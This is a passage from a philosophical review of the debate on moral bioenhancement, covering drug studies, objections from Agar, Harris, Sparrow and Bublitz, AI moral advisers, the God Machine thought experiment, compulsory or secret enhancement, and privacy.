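Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), which doctors prescribe for depression, seem to affect moral choices more directly. In 2010 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues compared citalopram, an SSRI, with a placebo and another drug in healthy volunteers. Volunteers on citalopram were less likely to approve of killing one person to save several, though only when the dilemma made the killing emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game.

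In a 2015 experiment, Crockett's team gave 89 people either citalopram or a placebo and let them earn money by giving electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. People on the placebo gave up about 44 pence per shock to spare the stranger, and people on citalopram gave up about 73 pence. To spare themselves, the placebo group gave up about 35 pence per shock and the citalopram group about 60.

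This is better evidence than the trust games that a drug can make people kinder to strangers, but Persson and Savulescu would have reasons to object to some of its effects. They reject the act-omission doctrine, and a drug that makes people refuse to kill one person to save five reinforces it. Someone who accepts more unfair offers also does less to enforce fairness, which is one of the two things Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen. And many millions of people already take SSRIs, so somebody would probably have noticed a large moral improvement.

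Writers on the subject have also discussed deep brain stimulation and genetic selection. Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, reviewed 85 articles and concluded that many overestimated what was feasible. They also found remarkably little discussion of safety and side effects. They recommended that the debate shift from improving all of humanity to treating people with moral pathologies. That would be more realistic, but it would not change the ordinary drivers and voters who, in Persson's account, are mostly responsible for climate change.

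*Moral Deficits, Moral Motivation and the Feasibility of Moral Bioenhancement* raises the further difficulty that the proposed treatments act almost entirely on feelings, while moral motivation also depends on thought. A drug might make a man feel sorrier for flood victims without making him see any connection between the flood and his flight to Spain.

### Too much of one virtue

Agar (2015), in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, does not object to the goal. He can imagine a treatment that gave everybody the outlook of a committed environmentalist such as Rachel Carson, and accepts that this might help people act together on the climate. But he thinks it very unlikely that any pill or injection will directly produce better moral judgements. A real treatment would strengthen one of the things that go into a judgement, such as sympathy, and could put it out of balance with the others. A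 juror who felt twice as much sympathy for a weeping defendant would not be a better juror if her sense of fairness stayed the same. Agar considers it "almost inevitable" that moral judgement would get worse in this way if anyone tried to improve moral motivation significantly by biomedical means.

Persson and Savulescu had answered a similar worry from Harris in 2011. They never proposed to strengthen sympathy alone, and they rely on the sense of justice to restrain other emotions. When Harris feared that treatment would weaken family ties, they replied that it would do so only where those ties lead to nepotism, which nobody should want to keep. They added that the cognitive enhancement Harris supports also has risks.

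This explains what a good treatment would do, but Agar doubts that anyone can make one. The experiments so far mostly support Agar, since the same drug made people more reluctant to harm others and less willing to resist unfairness. Still, "almost inevitable" seems too strong, because upbringing also develops some moral capacities more than others, and most people learn to correct for the imbalance.

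### Who would run the programme?

Andersson's main objection is a version of the bootstrapping problem that Persson and Savulescu admit they cannot solve. If people design the policies before anyone has been enhanced, the policies will reflect their moral defects. If they start with enhancement instead, some institution has to supervise the work, and its staff will have the same defects.

In the comments, Owen Schaefer replied, as Persson and Savulescu do, that moral education faces the same difficulty. Andersson accepted this but thought biomedical treatment was riskier. Schaefer also questioned how bad people have to be for Persson and Savulescu's argument to work. Perhaps people make good moral decisions most of the time and occasionally fail catastrophically. If so, they can use their usually reliable judgement to guard against the failures, much as legislators who sometimes drive too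 fast can still pass a sensible speed limit.

That shows the programme isn't self-defeating. But it doesn't answer the point, made by Andersson and by Buchanan and Powell, that people good enough to design the programme may not need it.

Another commenter suggested that enhancement could spread without a central programme. If a safe treatment existed and police forces, hospitals and banks preferred to hire people who had taken it, ambitious people would take it to advance their careers, and would then be better voters and parents as well. Someone else objected that employers and governments might pay for loyalty instead, which can conflict with concern for everyone. That seems a serious problem, because a bank that wants honest cashiers has no obvious reason to pay extra for cashiers who also care about people in distant countries such as Bangladesh.

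### Would better motives stop climate change?

Kulawska and Hauskeller (2018), in *Moral Enhancement and Climate Change*, conclude that moral enhancement most likely would not solve the climate crisis, for both theoretical and practical reasons. Good motives could fall short. For example, a woman who cares about people in 2150 as much as Persson and Savulescu would want may still have to drive to work if there is no bus. She also can't work out from her concern alone whether replacing her old car would do more good than keeping it.

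Concern for others also won't settle what each country owes. A commenter on Andersson's post argued that India sees climate change as a matter of colonial injustice, while the United States treats it as a pollution problem. More moral sensitivity might make both sides more certain that they are right.

However, Persson and Savulescu do not claim that better motives are enough. The woman with no bus could vote for a party that promised to provide one, and if most voters were like her, that party might win. Better motives could do more good through such votes than through individual sacrifices. But voters would also need knowledge to choose policies that work.

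Jan Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar, thinks Persson and Savulescu misidentify what drives the exploitation of natural resources. He argues that the causes are the production of goods and incessant economic growth, and that social processes can persist even when individual minds change. In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu agree about growth but argue that human psychology drives it. They say that if most people throughout history had shared the ideals of Diogenes, the Greek philosopher said to have lived in a barrel, humanity would not be close to exhausting the planet's resources. They grant that changing a few people would achieve little, even if these included a chief executive or a leading politician, but they don't believe that any social structure could survive unchanged if the minds of a large majority changed.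 They add that they would accept the fall of capitalism if saving the climate caused it.

They are right that an economy consists of what people do, but the effect of enhancement depends largely on how many people change. Suppose the owner of a cement works becomes more conscientious and pays to capture the carbon dioxide it emits. She has to charge more, so builders buy from her competitor. If the builders and their customers had changed too, they might pay the higher price, or vote for a law that made both firms capture their emissions. Bublitz's objection therefore has most force in the early stages of enhancement, when few people have changed, and those stages could last a long time if enhancement were voluntary.

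### AI as a moral adviser

Persson and Savulescu want people to seek "*whatever* means there are" and are not committed to drugs or genes. They say that if cognitive means turned out to be sufficient, so much the better. Savulescu, with Hannah Maslen and Alberto Giubilini, has proposed one such means, an AI adviser. As *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the user supplies his own moral principles, and the adviser works out impartially how he can best follow them in a particular situation.

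Galatolo and colleagues object that such an adviser could reinforce principles that were bad to begin with. Giubilini and Savulescu would rule out some principles, such as maximising suffering, but then the designers have to decide which ones to exclude. Galatolo and colleagues prefer an adviser that reasons with users and leaves the decision to them. When they tested open language models for this role, the results varied considerably, and the models had particular trouble with abductive reasoning (inferring the most plausible explanation from incomplete evidence).

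Even an excellent adviser might not help someone who already knows he ought to fly less and flies anyway. But conversation with an AI can still change people's moral views, as Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas alone and, a week later, to discuss the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One chatbot argued from moral rules, and the other for whatever would produce the most well-being overall.

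Each chatbot moved people towards its own principles. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they leaned towards rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they leaned towards overall well-being. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot leaned more towards rules than a control group did. The researchers linked this shift to lower support for proposed policies such as mandatory vaccination and restrictions on guns, which the chatbot had not been programmed to promote. They found no such link for the other chatbot.

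These are large changes for a few conversations, and a chatbot can reach far more people than a clinic. But Lyu and colleagues measured what people said about dilemmas and policies, and didn't check whether anyone behaved better. The direction of the change also depended on the designers' choices, so Andersson's worry about who runs the programme applies here too. By Persson and Savulescu's standards, the rule-based chatbot may have made people worse, since it strengthened a way of thinking in which doing harm is worse than allowing it.

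## Would moral enhancement take away freedom, and could it rightly be compulsory?

Harris would object to a treatment that left people unable to act badly, even if it made them more altruistic and just. He takes his argument from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." People often know what is good and fail to do it, and Harris thinks freedom lies entirely in the gap between knowing and doing. Someone who couldn't fall would have no choice about doing good, and Harris writes that "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He says he would not wish to give up freedom even to survive, though he might lack the courage to make that choice.

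### Is a better person less free?

Persson and Savulescu reply without taking a side on free will. Suppose first that choices can be free even if determinism is true, meaning that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including every choice. Then a treatment that causes people to do what they think is good leaves them as free as virtuous people already are. Some people could never bring themselves to rob a pensioner, and nobody calls them unfree. A treated person would refuse for the same reasons, and robbery would be impossible for her only in the same sense.

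If a choice is free only when earlier causes leave it open, then no treatment can fully determine what a free person does. Treatment can make a good choice more likely, but she can still choose badly, so she keeps her freedom to fall.

The first half of this reply is too simple. Philosophers who think that free choices can have fixed causes usually still think that some causes, such as brainwashing, take away a person's freedom. So it matters how the treatment works. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, say that enhancing sympathy means making people feel more of it "in response to reasons for it". Sympathy is always for somebody's suffering, so a drug that clouded people's awareness of suffering could not enhance their sympathy.

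That means their proposal would not bypass reason, but a real drug might not fit their description. Sparrow points out in *Better Living Through Chemistry* that ecstasy also encourages compassion, yet will often make people behave worse when morality requires them to follow a principle or help someone far away. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas says that an intervention that gave him a powerful new desire to donate to charity might restrict his freedom, because it could override what he really wants, but that one that made him less tempted to act against his own judgement need not. Stronger altruism could have either effect, since it might help a man who already thinks he should give more, or push a man who has never thought so.

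### A mechanism that never acts

Persson and Savulescu also deny that people need the freedom to fall to deserve praise. They adapt a thought experiment that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Imagine a woman deciding whether to hand in a wallet she has found. Unknown to her, a mechanism in her brain will make her decide to hand it in if she starts to decide to keep it, and will otherwise do nothing. She thinks it over and decides for her own reasons to hand it in, so the mechanism does nothing. She could not have decided otherwise, but she seems to deserve as much credit as an honest woman with no such mechanism, because the same thoughts led both women to their decision.

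Harris compares her to a man who is not free to leave a room because it is locked, though he doesn't know it. Persson and Savulescu agree that the man isn't free to leave but say that he still stays freely. Suppose he could get up and try the door, but doesn't bother because he wants to stay anyway. It would be odd for his staying freely to depend on a lock that he freely chose not to check.

Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, answers with examples of people who lose something without finding out. In one, an official cancels your passport, but you never try to travel. In another, a seriously ill woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case she needs it. Someone replaces the painkillers with sugar pills, and she dies without ever trying to take them. Harris thinks it absurd to say that she lost nothing.

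The two conclusions are compatible. Frankfurt's case is about whether someone deserves credit for what she did, while the sugar pills are about what else she could have done. The woman with the wallet can deserve full credit and still have lost an option, and Persson and Savulescu accept that she has. Philosophers still argue about Frankfurt's case, but it counts against Harris's claim that virtue needs the freedom to fall. It does not undermine his claim that hidden interference takes something from people. How much they lose depends on what the option was worth, and the option of ending an unbearable life is worth more than the option of stealing a wallet.

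### The God Machine

In a 2012 article, Savulescu and Persson extended the idle mechanism to everybody. They imagined a computer, the God Machine, that monitors all the mental states of every human being and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. It intervenes only to prevent grossly immoral acts such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide to commit one, or has just decided, the machine makes him change his mind or forget it. It leaves petty theft alone, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and is justified only when it prevents something worse.

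The God Machine is not moral enhancement in Persson and Savulescu's sense, because it doesn't improve anyone's motives. A man it stops from killing his brother may hate him as much as before. They don't think anyone is likely to build such a machine in the foreseeable future, "if ever". They use it to find out whether there is a good reason for the revulsion most people feel at the idea.

Savulescu and Persson defend the machine on the grounds that it would prevent people from becoming victims. The law already forbids murder, and the machine would make it impossible. They say in the 2012 article, as quoted by Specker and colleagues, that any loss "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims". Harris objects that people could no longer learn from their moral mistakes. The reply is that they could still learn from tax evasion, and that whatever anyone learns from torturing a child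 is not worth the harm to the child.

This is a strong reply. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, suggests an Aristotelian reading of the freedom to fall that may help Harris's side against the God Machine. But Pugh thinks anyone who uses this reading still has to explain why this freedom is worth more than moral behavior.

*Objections to the God machine thought experiment* argues that, with the machine in place, people could not justifiably praise themselves or others for refraining from terrible acts. The appeal to victims doesn't address this objection. A man who had never killed anyone couldn't know whether he was decent or whether the machine had stopped him from killing and made him forget. Frankfurt's case suggests that he deserves credit if the machine never intervened, but he couldn't find out whether it had.

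### Is it slavery?

Harris says that living under the God Machine would be like selling yourself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu answer that the machine restricts very little, and that laws also restrict people without making the citizens of decent states slaves. They admit that the machine goes further, since people can break a law and risk the punishment, but they think the horror of the acts the machine prevents justifies this.

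Sparrow bases an objection to the God Machine on the work of the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that being free means not being subject to someone else's power. In Pettit's example, a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Sparrow argues that whatever lets the God Machine stop a murderer could also let it control everyone's motives about anything, so it "removes their freedom altogether", even if it never uses that power.

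The comparison with law doesn't answer this, because a kind master restricts his slave even less than the law restricts a citizen. But in 2016, responding to Harris's question about who would regulate the machine, Persson and Savulescu suggested that a democratically elected assembly could review it regularly and, if people began committing some borderline act more often, add that act to those the machine prevents. This proposal could partly answer Sparrow, since Pettit himself allows that power over people does not dominate them if they effectively control it.

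But Persson and Savulescu put part of the machine beyond the assembly's control. Some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people without their consent, would be permanently on a black list, and others permanently on a white list of acts that the machine must allow. If members were about to vote to remove an act from either list, the machine would stop them from deciding to. Persson and Savulescu defend this by pointing out that democracies make mistakes, citing Hitler's rise to power.

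Germany drew a similar lesson after the war, and its constitution forbids some amendments, including any that would abandon the protection of human dignity. But German judges enforce that rule by striking down an amendment after legislators have voted freely. The God Machine would change the legislators' minds, which is a new kind of interference. A vote to ban a harmless act might be foolish, but it is less serious than murder, and the machine was supposed to leave lesser wrongs alone.

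Sparrow's objection is weaker if the machine is completely fixed, because only something that can decide to interfere can be like a master, and a fixed machine limits people only as a locked door limits a prisoner. But Harris doubts that the machine could just follow a programme. He thinks it would have to think for itself, and might then decide, for example, that sight leads people into temptation and make all future children blind. Even if the machine couldn't think for itself, the people who programmed it would have had enormous power over everyone else. So Persson and Savulescu have a good answer to the charge that the machine would leave people with hardly any choices, but not to Sparrow's question about who has power over whom.

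### Teaching and treating

Sparrow's related point matters more because it concerns treatments that someone might actually develop. A teacher who wants to change a pupil's values has to be ready to give reasons, and the pupil may answer back and even change the teacher's mind. Someone who uses a drug to change another person's values needs only to know that it works. Sparrow therefore thinks that moral education respects people's freedom and that biomedical treatment imposed by others reduces it, even if both have the same effect on the brain.

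Bublitz makes a similar argument, and Persson and Savulescu reply that nobody teaches small children to speak or count by appealing to their opinions. Sparrow accepts that infants can't argue, but says their teachers still owe them reasons they should be able to accept. This is a real difference between teaching and drug treatment, but it doesn't rule out treatment. A doctor can also explain what a drug does and why she recommends it, and a patient can argue with her and refuse.

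This suggests that consent matters more than whether the method is biological. Sparrow agrees that people who treat themselves may become more autonomous, meaning better able to live by their own considered aims. Savulescu, Douglas and Persson, in *Reply to Commentaries*, likewise think that moral bioenhancement is most likely to preserve autonomy if the person chooses it autonomously and it weakens a desire that limited her autonomy. But they add that enhancement could sometimes be justified even if it undermined autonomy.

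### Voluntary, compulsory or secret

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that if anyone ever developed safe moral enhancements, there would be strong reasons to make them obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water". They argued that the people who most need enhancement are the least likely to want it. This argument followed from their worry about a small malicious minority.

*Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias* (Rakić, 2014) agrees with Persson and Savulescu, against Harris, that the gap between what people do and what they think right is a serious problem. But Rakić wants enhancement to be voluntary. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (Gibson, 2020), he thinks compulsion would deprive people of a freedom essential to being human, and would therefore be a form of Ultimate Harm. He would keep education compulsory but only encourage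 people to accept biomedical treatment. To give them a selfish reason to volunteer, he argues that more moral people tend to be happier.

In their reply, published online in 2013 and in print in 2014, Persson and Savulescu still defended compulsion, although Rakić had described it as a view they "used to promote". Gibson reports that they argued that biology and physics already limit human choices, and that some limits nobody chose are good for us, such as disgust at eating faeces and reluctance to hurt others. Rakić answered in 2017 that free will has a threshold, and that compulsory enhancement would push people below it.

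Neither side quite settles the matter. Few people would want to lose their reluctance to hurt others, but that doesn't justify a government in strengthening it by force. Still, it is hard to believe that making everybody somewhat kinder would be a catastrophe comparable to the end of worthwhile life.

Persson and Savulescu later put more weight on choice. In *Biomedical moral enhancement*, they reply to Stefan Schlag that people can prepare in advance for their own weakness, a point they also made to Buchanan and Powell. They then tell Bublitz that some of the enhancements they have in mind can be voluntary, such as those that help people keep their resolutions.

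Harris accuses Persson and Savulescu of backpedalling. He says that in 2008 they wanted to *ensure* that nobody would use a weapon of mass destruction, but by 2016 they were talking about improving people's motivation. He also thinks they contradict themselves by defending the God Machine. In *Enharrisment* (2016), they reply that moral enhancement, unlike the God Machine, need not undermine freedom. They argue that the God Machine could still be justified because freedom has to be weighed against other values, such as well-being.

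That is not a contradiction, but Harris is right that the emphasis has changed. Persson and Savulescu could also say that some enhancement can be voluntary and still favor compelling people to accept the rest, so they have softened their position on compulsion without clearly giving it up.

The case for compulsion is weakest when most of the people compelled are harmless. If, hypothetically, one person in 100,000 were an attacker, a government would have to treat 99,999 people who would never attack anyone for each attacker it treated. Vaccination laws also apply to people who may never infect anyone, but vaccines, unlike moral enhancement, aren't supposed to change what people care about.

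Gibson tries to get the benefits of compulsory enhancement without compelling anyone. Vaccination protects even unvaccinated people once enough others are immune, because the disease has too few people left to infect. He thinks bad behaviour spreads in a similar way, and cites research suggesting that rudeness passes from person to person at work, even to people who never met the first offender. Suppose each rude person makes two others rude. If a treatment made just over half the staff immune, each rude person would make fewer than one other person rude, and the rudeness would die out. Good behaviour spreads too, so untreated people would also learn from the treated.

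This might work for attitudes to flying or driving, which people partly pick up from those around them. It would help less with terrorists, who often seek out people who agree with them, much as measles still spreads in communities where many parents refuse the vaccine. Gibson accepts that herd immunity would not directly stop small groups from deliberately causing Ultimate Harm, and that police and counterterrorism agencies would still have to deal with them. He also admits that no one knows what share of people would have to volunteer, and that it might be too high to reach without compulsion. People's reluctance to be vaccinated against COVID-19 makes him doubt Rakić's hope that the prospect of happiness would persuade enough people to volunteer.

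In 2019, the American philosopher Parker Crutchfield argued that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, the authorities should give it to people without telling them. He reasoned that compulsory enhancement would be a public health measure, and that a secret programme would promote public health values such as liberty, equality and utility better than an open one. People who didn't know about the programme couldn't refuse it, so the authorities wouldn't need to threaten or punish them.

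But a secret programme has the same fault as the switched painkillers, because it takes a choice away and hides the loss. Sparrow's objection about power is also strongest here. People who don't know about a drug can't campaign against it or vote out the council, as residents who dislike fluoride in their water can, and they can't tell a doctor that it is making them ill. Sparrow warns that any technology that reliably changes motives could be used to make people docile, which he expects to be much easier than making them act for the right reasons. He also fears that dictators would claim to be morally enhanced, and that bad science would support the claim. Crutchfield's conclusion is conditional, and it may be a better reason to doubt compulsion than to accept secrecy.

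### Surveillance and the right to privacy

If voluntary enhancement won't reach the most dangerous people, a government may want to watch them instead. Persson and Savulescu argue in their book that this would not violate a moral right to privacy, because there isn't one. They mean by this a right that other people not acquire true beliefs about you. Someone who breaks into your house to read your diary violates your other rights, and may do so again if he blackmails you with what he learns. In their view, merely learning what you wrote violates no right.

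They have two main arguments for this. First, people can't simply choose whether to believe something, so it would be odd to have a duty not to believe it. Second, if people had a right to privacy, an all-knowing God would constantly violate it and so couldn't be morally perfect, but the idea of a God who is both all-knowing and morally perfect seems consistent. They use the same comparison to defend the God Machine, which also reads everyone's mind.

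Bublitz offers two counterexamples. One is stalking, and the other is gawking at a woman whom some misfortune has left naked and helpless in the street. Persson and Savulescu agree that gawking is wrong, but say it is wrong because it exploits a situation that the onlooker could not have put her in without violating her rights over her own body. They compare gawking to spending money that a stranger has transferred to your account by mistake.

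They also think states can justifiably give people a *legal* right not to be stalked. They argue that nobody has a moral right not to be watched for a minute, and that the mere passage of time can't create one. But someone who follows a woman for weeks probably has plans that she wouldn't agree to, so the law may stop him before he carries them out. The law may restrict gun ownership for the same reason, even if simply owning a gun isn't wrong.

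The point about time is not convincing. A neighbour who plays the trumpet all night wrongs people, even though playing it for a minute would not. Their account also has trouble with the case of a man who watches a woman undress through her window from his own flat, and never tells anyone or does anything else. He hasn't entered her home, he has no further plans, and she was not in a situation that someone could have put her in only by violating her rights. Most people would still say he wronged her by watching.

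Part of the disagreement is about words, because Bublitz takes a right to privacy to cover both the collection and the *use* of private information, while Persson and Savulescu take it to cover only acquisition. They also reply that privacy has no bearing on whether moral bioenhancement is permissible, since enhancement changes people's minds and a right to privacy would only stop others from finding out what is in them. That is correct, but it doesn't address surveillance. Persson and Savulescu allow that a legal right to privacy might rest on the common good, and a government that fears an attack will say the common good requires it to watch more people.
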